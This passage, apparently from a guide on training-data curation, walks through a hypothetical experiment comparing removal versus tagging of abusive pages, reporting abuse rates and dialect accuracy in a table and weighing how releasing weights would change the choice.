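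The developer uses a language model to sort the million pages into the same three groups, and reviewers check a separate sample of the dialect pages for errors. One version of the training data then leaves out the instructions, tags the abusive pages and keeps the harmless ones unchanged. The developer compares it with three other versions, using three seeds and two model sizes, for 24 runs in total. The test has 2,000 prompts that might draw out abuse and 300 questions in the dialect, enough to detect a fall of 10 points. The larger models give these average results:

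| Training data | Abusive replies | After further fine-tuning | Accuracy on dialect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 4.0% | 5.0% | 80% |
| Random 0.5% removed | 4.0% | 5.1% | 80% |
| All flagged pages removed | 2.0% | 3.1% | 62% |
| Sorted and tagged | 1.5% | 2.4% | 79% |

Removing the flagged pages halves the rate of abusive replies, and the random control shows that this is not simply because there is less data. But removal also lowers accuracy in the dialect by 18 points, a drop that would hardly affect an overall average. The sorted version avoids that loss. The test is too small to show whether an abuse rate of 1.5% is really better than 2.0%, but the sorted version only needs to match removal on abuse to be the better choice. The smaller models show the same pattern, and prompts that imitate the tagged pages do not bring the abuse back, so the developer chooses the sorted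 version.

The decision would be different if the developer planned to release the weights, because users could then prompt the model with the tag for abusive text. The developer could instead remove the abusive pages along with the instructions and keep the harmless half. If the dialect still lost some of its pages, the developer could give the remaining ones more weight and run the same tests again.
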